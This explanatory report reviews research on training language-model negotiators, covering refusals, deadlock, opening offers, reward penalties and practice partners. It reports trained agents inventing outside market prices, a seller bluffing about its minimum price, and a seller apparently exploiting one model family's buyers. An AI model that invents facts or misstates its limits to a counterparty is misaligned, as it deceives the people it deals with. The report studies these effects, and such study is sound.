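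The same incentive can favour other false claims. After fine-tuning, the buyer referred to market prices or comparable items in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7%, even though the game supplied no outside prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer made some of these references up and treat this as a fault in the training.

### Saying no in order to bargain

Training also made the models more likely to reject proposals. Explicit rejections rose from no more than 3% of their moves to about 14% in Deal or No Deal and 20% in the job negotiation. After training, the models usually accompanied a rejection with a counterproposal or an explanation of which terms were unacceptable. Much of this is ordinary bargaining, though a benchmark that counted refusals would record it as growing stubbornness.

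In the game of dividing camping supplies, these refusals could keep the model from conceding too much. In one example, the untrained model asked for all three packages of food, then dropped its request to one after a single rejection. The trained model refused to go below two packages and gave up supplies it needed less. Over many games, training reduced the share in which the model conceded too much from 17.3% to 13.6%. Fine-tuning alone, which taught the model by imitation, had raised that share to 29.4%.

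In a game about scheduling meetings, the refusals cost agreements. The model represented someone whose preferred times conflicted with the other party's, and there was always some time when both were free. Before training on this game, it scheduled a meeting in 92% of cases, but it got its user the best available time in only 16%. After training, it scheduled a meeting in 74% and got the best time in 38%. (The "before" figures come from a version already trained on Marketplace, which Hua and colleagues used as a stand-in.)

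Deadlock rose substantially, from 8% to 26%, in a game without price anchors. The user still did better overall, because accepting the worst available time earned the model nothing, the same as failing to schedule a meeting. The deadlocks may have been worse for the other person, who wanted a meeting.

### Sellers that name their terms first

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) trained sellers instead of buyers and compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion effective parameters. The sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as price, delivery and service. The buyers were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini during training, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra in the final test.

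The seller earned between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on how good the contract was for it, and −0.3 for failing to agree within 12 rounds. There were also small penalties for badly formatted messages and slow negotiations. Each seller took part in the same 1,152 test negotiations.

The researchers also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model. The table gives results at three times the lowest rate they tried, and at ten times that rate for one of the smallest sellers. Each cell shows the figures before and after training.

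| Seller | Learning rate | Named terms in first message | Average score | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | Triple | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.422 → 0.460 | 93.9% → 94.8% |
| 4.5B | Triple | 4.4% → 20.7% | 0.429 → 0.518 | 99.7% → 100% |
| 12B | Triple | 2.4% → 76.6% | 0.525 → 0.601 | 100% → 99.9% |
| 31B | Triple | 26.0% → 99.7% | 0.542 → 0.623 | 100% → 100% |
| 2.3B | Tenfold | 0.4% → 94.2% | 0.422 → 0.473 | 93.9% → 87.6% |

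Training clearly taught the two largest sellers to make a concrete offer sooner, but it is harder to say whether their first offers also became more extreme. Sellers were prompted to start conversationally, and before training most of them named no terms in their first message, so there was usually no opening demand to compare with those made after training.

Those early offers favoured the seller. When the 12B and 31B sellers opened with terms, they named more than six terms on average, about 70% of the contract. If the buyers had accepted these openings unchanged, the sellers would have scored 0.741 and 0.757. The final deals scored 0.128 and 0.135 less. The sellers conceded part of what they had asked for, much as o3 did in the Yale tournament, but still finished well above their scores before training.

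In one test negotiation, the 12B seller made a concession of this kind over a car. The buyer said that $42,500 was over its budget and offered $40,000. The seller replied that it would take $40,000 if the deal also included an annual service plan and accessories. The buyer agreed to the service plan but not the accessories, and the seller accepted.

### Did the early offers cause the gains?

At the lowest learning rate, the share of negotiations in which the trained seller opened with terms rose with model size, from 1.6% to 4.4%, 35.8% and 75.4%. The gains in score rose in the same order, from almost zero to 0.023, 0.063 and 0.078, but this pattern alone does not show that opening with terms caused the gains.

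Tripling the rate breaks this pattern. The 4.5B seller then had the largest gain, 0.089, although it opened with terms in only 20.7% of negotiations. The 31B seller gained 0.080, and the difference between the two could be chance. Even the 2.3B seller gained 0.037, although it almost never named a term in its first message. A model can therefore learn to negotiate better without an early anchor.

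The 4.5B seller seems to have learned to make mutually beneficial trades instead, since more than half of its improvement came from terms where such trades were possible. For the two largest sellers, at least three-quarters of the improvement came from terms such as price, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Tabacof and Joglekar note that an early offer might still have helped the larger sellers, because previous work found that buyers tend to favour the first proposal they receive. They did not test this with fixed openings.

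The trained 31B seller took a smaller share of its gain from buyers in the run where it opened with terms more often. At the lowest learning rate, buyers' losses equaled 93% of the seller's gain. At the tripled rate, where the seller opened with terms in nearly every negotiation, they equaled only 48%, and the rest of the gain was new value for the two sides together. These negotiations were also shorter, averaging 7.3 turns, compared with 10.3 before training. Perhaps a full proposal in the first message makes it easier to see what the parties could trade, though two training runs are far too few to establish that.

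The effect of model size is also uncertain. At the two lower learning rates, larger models generally opened with terms more often after training, and the 31B model already did so in a quarter of negotiations before training. But the two smallest models have a different architecture from the two largest, and the researchers trained each combination of size and rate only once. The 2.3B seller opened with terms 94.2% of the time when trained at ten times the lowest rate, so a small model can learn to do this.

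The improvements were also less reliable in used-car sales, the one business setting of nine that the researchers held out of training. At the tripled rate, the 31B seller scored highest across all nine settings but gained only 0.006 on used cars, which is indistinguishable from zero. With just 128 car negotiations per seller, the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

### A seller that stopped conceding

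The 2.3B seller trained at ten times the lowest rate is the clearest case in these studies of a model that learned to refuse. It failed to reach a deal in about 143 of the 1,152 negotiations, roughly twice as many as before training. In those failed negotiations, it repeated the same refusal in all twelve of its turns, so its offer had become final by conduct, in the sense used earlier.

Refusing also raised the seller's average score. The seller's score in closed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.582, which more than offset the penalties for the extra failures. The combined value of the closed deals did not change, so the seller's entire gain in those deals came from the buyers.

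But the gain depended on the buyer. The seller scored 0.112 more than before training against GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.012 less against Claude Sonnet 5, a drop that could be chance. Both buyers in training were GPT models. Tabacof and Joglekar think the seller had learned to exploit GPT buyers, but they tested only one buyer from each company, so they can't tell whether the difference comes from the model family or the particular model.

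This seller's refusals are hard to interpret because its messages had other problems. It leaked fragments of computer code into 91.6% of them, began more than half with "I appreciate", and sent buyers unfilled template text, such as a placeholder for its specialty. A model whose output has lost much of its variety may repeat a refusal for the same reason it repeats an opening phrase. It would look rigid to the buyer without having calculated that the buyer would give in.

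The same change was smaller at the lowest learning rate. The 2.3B seller's deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9% and its score in closed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.496, and these two effects cancelled out. This seller opened with terms in only 1.6% of negotiations, so its extra failures can't have come mainly from early anchors. They were concentrated in company acquisitions, job offers and partnership breakups, where its deal rates were between 74% and 80%.

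Training can weaken refusals too, as Bergemann and colleagues found when reinforcement learning eroded the selectivity that their models had learned by imitation.

Tabacof and Joglekar did not include a scripted seller that names one fixed offer and waits for the buyer to accept it. Such a script can't persuade, trade or adjust its price, so if it scored nearly as well as the seller that stopped conceding, refusing to concede would be enough to explain that seller's gain.

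## Why does training sometimes cause deadlock and sometimes remove it?

Reinforcement learning caused one small Gemma seller to repeat its refusals until time ran out. A buyer of Amazon goods also deadlocked for part of its training, but further training raised its deal rate to about 90%. How much reward the model loses when a negotiation fails and how readily its practice opponent concedes probably explain much of the difference.

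### What a failed deal costs

Suppose an agent makes a single demand for a share x of the surplus, and its opponent accepts with probability 1 − x. A demand for everything always fails, and a demand for nothing always succeeds. If the deal fails, the agent pays a penalty L. Its expected reward is

x(1 − x) − Lx.

Asking for a little more raises the payoff from a deal but makes a deal less likely. The two effects balance when 1 − 2x − L = 0, so the best demand is x = (1 − L)/2.

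With no penalty for deadlock, the agent demands 0.50 of the surplus and fails half the time. With a penalty of 0.3, it demands 0.35 and fails 35% of the time. In the bicycle sale, where the surplus is 40, the seller's price would drop from 80 to 74. The seller's average gain, before subtracting the penalty, would fall from 10 to 9.1, while the buyer's would rise from 10 to 16.9. A modest penalty can therefore prevent many deadlocks while only slightly reducing the agent's average gain before penalties. But an agent that fails half the time without a penalty is maximizing its average reward, not malfunctioning.

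A penalty also encourages bad deals when no good deal exists. A seller who needs 60 for the bicycle and loses 12 whenever talks fail would rather sell it for 50, a loss of 10, than walk away.

Tabacof and Joglekar set a penalty of 0.3 for failing to reach a deal, on a scale where the seller's worst possible contract scores 0, so any contract was better than none. They chose the penalty before training and never varied it, so it's impossible to tell from their results how many deadlocks it prevented. Even with the penalty, the smallest seller model closed fewer deals after training. This is consistent with the calculation, in which the best demand under the same penalty fails 35% of the time.

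### How readily the opponent yields

An opponent that yields more easily is one whose chance of accepting falls more slowly as the demand grows. The table compares three opponents.

| Chance of accepting a demand x | Chance of accepting an even split | Best demand and failure rate, no penalty | Best demand and failure rate, penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | 50% | 0.50, 50% | 0.35, 35% |
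| 1 − x² | 75% | 0.58, 33% | 0.49, 24% |
| 1 − x⁴ | 94% | 0.67, 20% | 0.62, 14% |

Against a softer opponent, the agent demands more and fails less. Training can therefore teach a model to demand more while its deal rate stays high. But an agent that has learned to demand 0.67 would fail 67% of the time against the tougher opponent in the top row. Its average gain there would still be 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the best possible demand, so further training against that opponent would only weakly push it to ask for less.

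Two copies of this agent would do much worse. If they made their demands simultaneously, as in Nash's game, the demands would total 134% of the surplus and the agents would never reach a deal.

Most negotiations involve more than one demand. An agent that can start with a high demand and lower it, as o3 did in the Yale tournament, doesn't have to risk the deal on its first price. In a longer negotiation, x is better read as the smallest share the agent will settle for.

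### Imitation that halved a seller's deals

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in the environment they had built for their tournament. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate, turn by turn, transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating against itself.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, Qwen played buyer or seller at random against GPT-4.1, which didn't learn. Like the Amazon buyer, Qwen made eight attempts at each negotiation, and the program reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average.

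The researchers tested every stage on 400 feasible cases and 400 cases with no good deal. The opponents were GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which Qwen had not bargained against in training.

Imitation raised the surplus share in closed deals by 15 to 40 percentage points in all eight combinations of model size, role and opponent. It also lowered the deal rate in six of the eight. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. These are some of the clearest examples:

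| Model and measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller, deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller, deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B buyer, surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer, surplus share | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |

Imitation made the 14B seller tougher, but the resulting deadlocks lowered its average share of the surplus. Before training, it averaged 0.38 of the surplus per feasible case against GPT-4.1, counting failures as zero. After imitation, the sellers' share of the surplus in closed deals was at most 68% at any price level, so the 14B seller's average can't have exceeded 0.34. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 0.40.

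After imitation, the 8B buyer's deal rate against GPT-4.1 instead rose from 53.5% to 69.8%, and its average gain more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.28. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this model was so weak at first that it mainly learned from the transcripts how to bargain coherently.

The 14B seller could already reach deals. It may have copied DeepSeek-R1's high demands without learning when R1 drops them. The demonstrations also showed R1 bargaining against a copy of itself, and conceding at a pace that works against R1 might not work against GPT-4.1. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

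### Does the reward explain the reversal?

The researchers attribute the reversal to the reward they used in training. A model could earn up to half a point each for well-formed messages, commands that ran properly and consistent offers. If it closed a deal, it also earned its share of the surplus, from 0 to 1.

A seller that followed every rule therefore got 1.5 for walking away and 2.1 for a deal that gave it 60% of the surplus. It also got 1.5 for selling at a loss, because the surplus part of the reward never went below zero and the consistency part didn't check the reservation price. Bergemann and colleagues argue that this pushed the models towards closing deals, since a deal could raise the reward above 1.5 and walking away could not.

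This account fits the 8B seller's mistakes fairly well. When no good deal existed and GPT-4.1 was the buyer, the untrained 8B seller sold at a loss in 4.0% of cases. Imitation cut that to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4.0%. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%, higher than before any training. But the reward scored a losing sale the same as walking away, and the 14B seller, with the same reward, sold at a loss in at most 0.25% of these cases at every stage.

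The account is less convincing about the lost surplus, because a reward of zero for failure doesn't necessarily teach a model to concede easily. The Amazon buyer that Liu and colleagues trained also got zero for failing to reach a feasible deal, and it learned to demand more.

A further problem is that reinforcement learning did not maximise the 8B buyer's surplus against GPT-4.1. The buyer's average gain was 0.28 after imitation. After reinforcement learning, it took 20.4% of the surplus in its deals, so its average gain could not have exceeded 0.20 even if every negotiation had ended in a deal.

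Other features of the training probably contributed. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points had nothing to do with price, so the model may have become better at formatting but worse at bargaining. Negotiations that outgrew the training memory limit also received a total reward of zero. Bergemann and colleagues arranged for these attempts to have almost no direct effect on the model, but a zero could still have lowered its group's average and made quick agreements score better by comparison. The pilot study didn't vary these features one at a time.

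They propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price. That should reduce sales at a loss, but it would give a model no new reason to hold out for a better price when several prices would be acceptable. They also suggest teaching models to respect their limits before rewarding them for surplus, and having them practise against a variety of opponents.

### A practice partner that gives in

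The danger of training against a partner that concedes too easily has been known since early in this research. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. They trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to improve it against a fixed copy of the imitator. In one version, the agent also planned each message by simulating the rest of the conversation.

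| Agent | Agreement with the imitator | Agreement with people | Average score with the imitator | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The scores are out of 10 and count a failed deal as zero. Against the imitator, training seemed to improve everything. With people, the most heavily optimised agent failed almost twice as often as the imitator did and scored no higher. (Some failures may have been clerical, because both sides had to record the same division.)

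Lewis and colleagues found that the trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand each turn. This worked on the imitator, but people often preferred zero points to giving in. The systems were tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models. But the mechanism is the same as in the calculation. An agent learned its demands from a partner that gave in easily, then made the same demands of partners that didn't.

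*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why the imitator conceded so easily. About 80% of the human dialogues ended in agreement, so a model that copied them learned to agree. In one transcript, it accepts a division worth 0 points to it and 8 out of 10 to the trained agent.

Two copies of the trained agent also negotiated with each other. In one game, they had to divide one book, two hats and two balls. The first agent valued each hat at 3 points, the second valued each ball at 3, and both valued the book at 2. The first could have taken the hats and the second the balls, and whichever gave up the book would still have scored 6. They were still arguing over the book when they reached the turn limit, so both scored zero.

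Chawla and colleagues then changed the practice partner while leaving the agent's reward purely selfish. Each resulting agent negotiated with about 100 people.

| Practice partner | No agreement with people | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imitator | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| An agent rewarded for equal scores | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| A selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |

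Practice against a selfish partner halved the number of failed negotiations, even though deadlock carried no penalty. The agent's score in the deals it closed fell slightly, from 6.96 points to 6.54. The partner's effect on failures was statistically significant, but the differences in the agents' own scores were not.

Changing the reward also reduced failures. When Chawla and colleagues subtracted three-quarters of the gap between the two sides' scores from the agent's own score, failures with people dropped to between 5% and 6%, whichever partner the agent had practised with. In this game, the agents trained this way scored about as well for themselves as the selfish ones.

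Chawla and colleagues tried training an agent with many kinds of partner but found the training unstable, possibly because the dialogues were too short for the agent to work out which kind of partner it was facing.

### Trained sellers meet trained buyers

In their market with several buyers, Liu and colleagues used buyers that had already learned to haggle in the Amazon experiment, and froze them so that only the seller was still learning. The seller earned zero if it ended without a sale and −1 if it broke a rule, for instance by offering to sell below cost.

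The Amazon buyer had pushed for better prices before it learned to close deals reliably. This seller instead first stopped selling below cost, then raised its deal rate from about 46% to 62% while making very little profit. Its prices rose only after that, until it was capturing about 68% of the gap between its cost and the list price.

Training may have had different effects because the opponents differed. The Amazon buyer practised against an untrained seller, and its reward rose at first as it bid lower. In the market with several buyers, the seller faced opponents that had already learned to refuse bad prices, so at first it struggled to make any sales. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of opponents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

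On new products, the trained seller made a sale in 82.8% of markets, compared with 35.5% before training and 68.0% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. In every market, one buyer could afford at least the list price, so a deal was always possible.

Liu and colleagues then increased the number of buyers from three to five and gave the seller nine messages instead of seven. The buyers' budgets varied more freely, they chose their own opening offers, and they came from several stages of the earlier training. All twelve comparison models, including the untrained version of the seller, closed sales more often than before, but the trained seller's rate fell to 70.7%. The strongest general-purpose models closed between 88% and 96% of their negotiations.

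The trained seller still earned the most, with an average reward of 0.54 against 0.40 for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues call its behavior "strategic selectivity", a willingness to walk away from deals of little value. That term would fit a seller that could keep the item for a later buyer, but this one had no later buyers, so it earned nothing when it refused a small profit and then failed to sell. Its failures look more like the result of a risk that raised its average reward, as in the calculation.

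In one transcript, a buyer tested a seller's declared limit. The seller was offering a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and told the buyer, "I cannot accept less than list price." The buyer refused to pay that much but raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and eventually to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The stated limit was false, since the seller's cost was $18.75. This single example doesn't show how often the seller bluffed.

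A follow-up, *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives the seller several products to match with several buyers, who are again trained and frozen. Refusing a profitable offer can be sensible in this setting, because each buyer takes at most one product and might be willing to pay much more for a different one.

### Training both sides at once

Researchers have practical reasons for training only one side. When Lewis and colleagues trained both agents, the agents' language drifted away from human language. Bergemann and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 fixed partly because two models that adapt to each other can settle into degenerate behavior. As a result, there is little evidence on whether training both sides makes deadlock more common.

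*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to play both sides of three language games, two of which involve bargaining. The paper is about a stall in learning, which is the "impasse" in its title, rather than failed deals.

The scoring also removes the usual penalty for deadlock. The player who ends up with more gets +1, the other gets −1, and both get 0 if they tie or run out of turns. Under these rules, a bicycle seller should refuse a price of 79, which would give the seller 19 and the buyer 21. Accepting it would count as a loss for the seller, whereas no deal counts as a draw. Even an equal split that made both players better off would score no higher than failing to agree.

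As a 4-billion-parameter model went through ordinary training, its reward rose and its games got longer, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model collapsed. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to its games all starting to end the same way. The model learns from the difference between a game's result and the expected result, so it stops learning when every game ends alike and that difference is zero.

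They responded by giving extra weight to rare outcomes, which raised the model's average win rate in the Negotiation game to 32.4%, compared with 20.7% for the best alternative method. They report wins rather than deal rates, so we can't tell whether the players agreed more often. A run would count as stalled if every game timed out, but also if the first player always won.

But the same arithmetic matters for real deadlocks. Suppose a model makes eight independent attempts at each negotiation, as Qwen did in the Yale experiments. At a deal rate of 50%, more than 99% of these groups of eight contain both successes and failures. At a deal rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain only failures. Every attempt in such a group earns the same reward for its outcome, so the model learns nothing from the group about which price to ask.

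Reinforcement learning could therefore easily correct the 14B seller's deadlocks after imitation, because about half its attempts still succeeded. Two completely rigid agents would be much harder to retrain. A penalty for failure wouldn't help, since subtracting 0.3 from eight equal rewards leaves them equal. The agents would need practice against a partner that sometimes agrees.
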